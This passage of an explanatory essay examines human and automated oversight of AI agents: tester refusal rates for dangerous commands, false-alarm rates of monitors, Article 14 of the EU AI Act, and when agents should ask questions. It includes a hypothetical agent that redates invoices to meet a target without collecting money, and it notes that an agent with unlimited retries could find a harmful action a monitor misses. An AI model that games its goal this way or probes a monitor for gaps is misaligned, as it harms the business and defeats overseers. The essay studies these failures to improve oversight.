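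Anthropic ran a larger experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

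The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than an ordinary user. The company was also testing its own product, before making the automated check the default. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent fits what Bainbridge described.

The testers refused only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so using both would have caught 943 commands instead of 937. For this kind of request, a tired person adds almost nothing to a fairly good automated check. People are probably more useful where the automated check lacks information, such as whether the manager really agreed to a new due date.

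*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends measuring how well oversight works instead of assuming it does. The office could plant one redated invoice in the manager's approvals each week and record how often the manager notices it. The planted cases might also keep the manager alert, although Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest the effect could wear off quickly.

### One true alarm in 23

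If people can't watch everything, an automated monitor could watch instead and alert them only when something looks wrong. But when errors are rare, most of the alarms may be false. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of the wrong actions and 2 per cent of the correct ones. It raises 90 true alarms and 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 false ones, so only about one alarm in 23 is true.

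The table shows how the result changes with the monitor. The last two rows use rates that Anthropic measured for the two-stage automated check on its coding agent. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage then reasons about what the filter flagged.

| Monitor | Wrong actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 2% of the rest | 90 | 1,998 | 1 in 23 |
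| Catches 99%, flags 2% of the rest | 99 | 1,998 | 1 in 21 |
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of the rest | 90 | 999 | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 93 | about 8,490 | 1 in 92 |
| Anthropic's two stages together | 83 | about 400 | 1 in 6 |

Catching nearly every wrong action hardly changes the share of alarms that are true, and halving the false-alarm rate almost doubles it. But fewer false alarms can mean more missed errors. Anthropic's second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, while raising the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure is based on only 52 real cases. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

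*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that the check missed well over 17 per cent, particularly because it did not examine some file edits. Redating an invoice also looks like an ordinary edit, so a monitor designed to stop deletions and data leaks might let it pass.

At two minutes each, the 2,088 alarms in the first row would take one person about 70 hours to review. Nearly all would be false, and people stop paying attention during this kind of work. The monitor would catch 90 of the 100 wrong actions, but if the reviewer recognised 54 per cent of those true alarms, the rate at which Fan and Chang's students caught errors, only about 49 would be stopped. An alarm does show the reviewer where to look, and Shafto's readers corrected many more errors when she marked the places. But a long series of false alarms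 gives people a reason to dismiss the next one. When Anthropic used automated monitors to find flawed training exercises, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms, and the exercises stayed in training longer than they should have.

Radpour regards a false alarm as friction and a missed hazard as a possible catastrophe. That is fair for a single alarm, but thousands of false alarms can cause people to miss a real hazard. One remedy is to handle most alarms without involving people. Anthropic's automated check blocks the suspicious action and tells the agent to find a safer way, so after a false alarm the agent usually just has to try again. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the check refers the matter to the user. This limit is important because an agent with unlimited attempts might eventually find a harmful action that the check allows.

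### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar means. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

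When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules for high-risk AI, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that only handles a company's invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

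The requirement about automation bias looks like the weakest part. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues knew that the automatic checks were incomplete, but most of the silent defects still got through. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can explain the problem in a manual, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer must approve in an hour. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

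The rule about two people is more concrete, and it matters that they work separately. Suppose each reviewer misses 46 per cent of errors, as Fan and Chang's students did. If their misses are independent, 21 per cent of errors get past both reviewers. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, perhaps because the second person can see the first one's decision, 31 per cent do.

### Systems that ask

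A system that asked at the right moments would need fewer of these checks. The off-switch game gives a theoretical reason to train systems to be uncertain about what people want, since a system that is sure of its objective gains nothing by asking. In the invoice case, one question about whether redating was acceptable would have prevented the problem, and only the agent could have asked it before the first date changed.

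But questions use up people's attention. Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of causing a £1,000 loss, and answering a question about it takes £2 of the manager's time. If the manager always answers correctly, the question prevents an expected loss of £10, well above the £2. If the manager catches only 17 per cent of the bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, it prevents £1.70. At 5 per cent, it prevents 50p. An agent that asks about everything can wear down the manager's attention until none of its questions is worth the time it takes, including those about the few actions that matter.

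Users' preferences fit this calculation. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 respondents wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had turned off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about the commands it runs. An agent that asks too many questions can therefore leave people less protected than one that asks a few.

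Developers also have to train models to judge when to ask a question. A model rewarded for every question would ask about trivial details, such as the colour of the letterhead, while one penalised for unnecessary questions, as the released version of Mythos 5 was, may learn to guess. Training exercises could include some jobs that require a question and others in which the records already contain the answer. It is harder to train the model to notice that "reduce the count" and "collect the money" might require different actions.

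The office can require the agent, before it changes any record, to submit a plan stating how much money each step should bring in. If the agent planned to reissue forty invoices, it would have to give the amount as zero or claim a figure that the manager could check against the bank statement.
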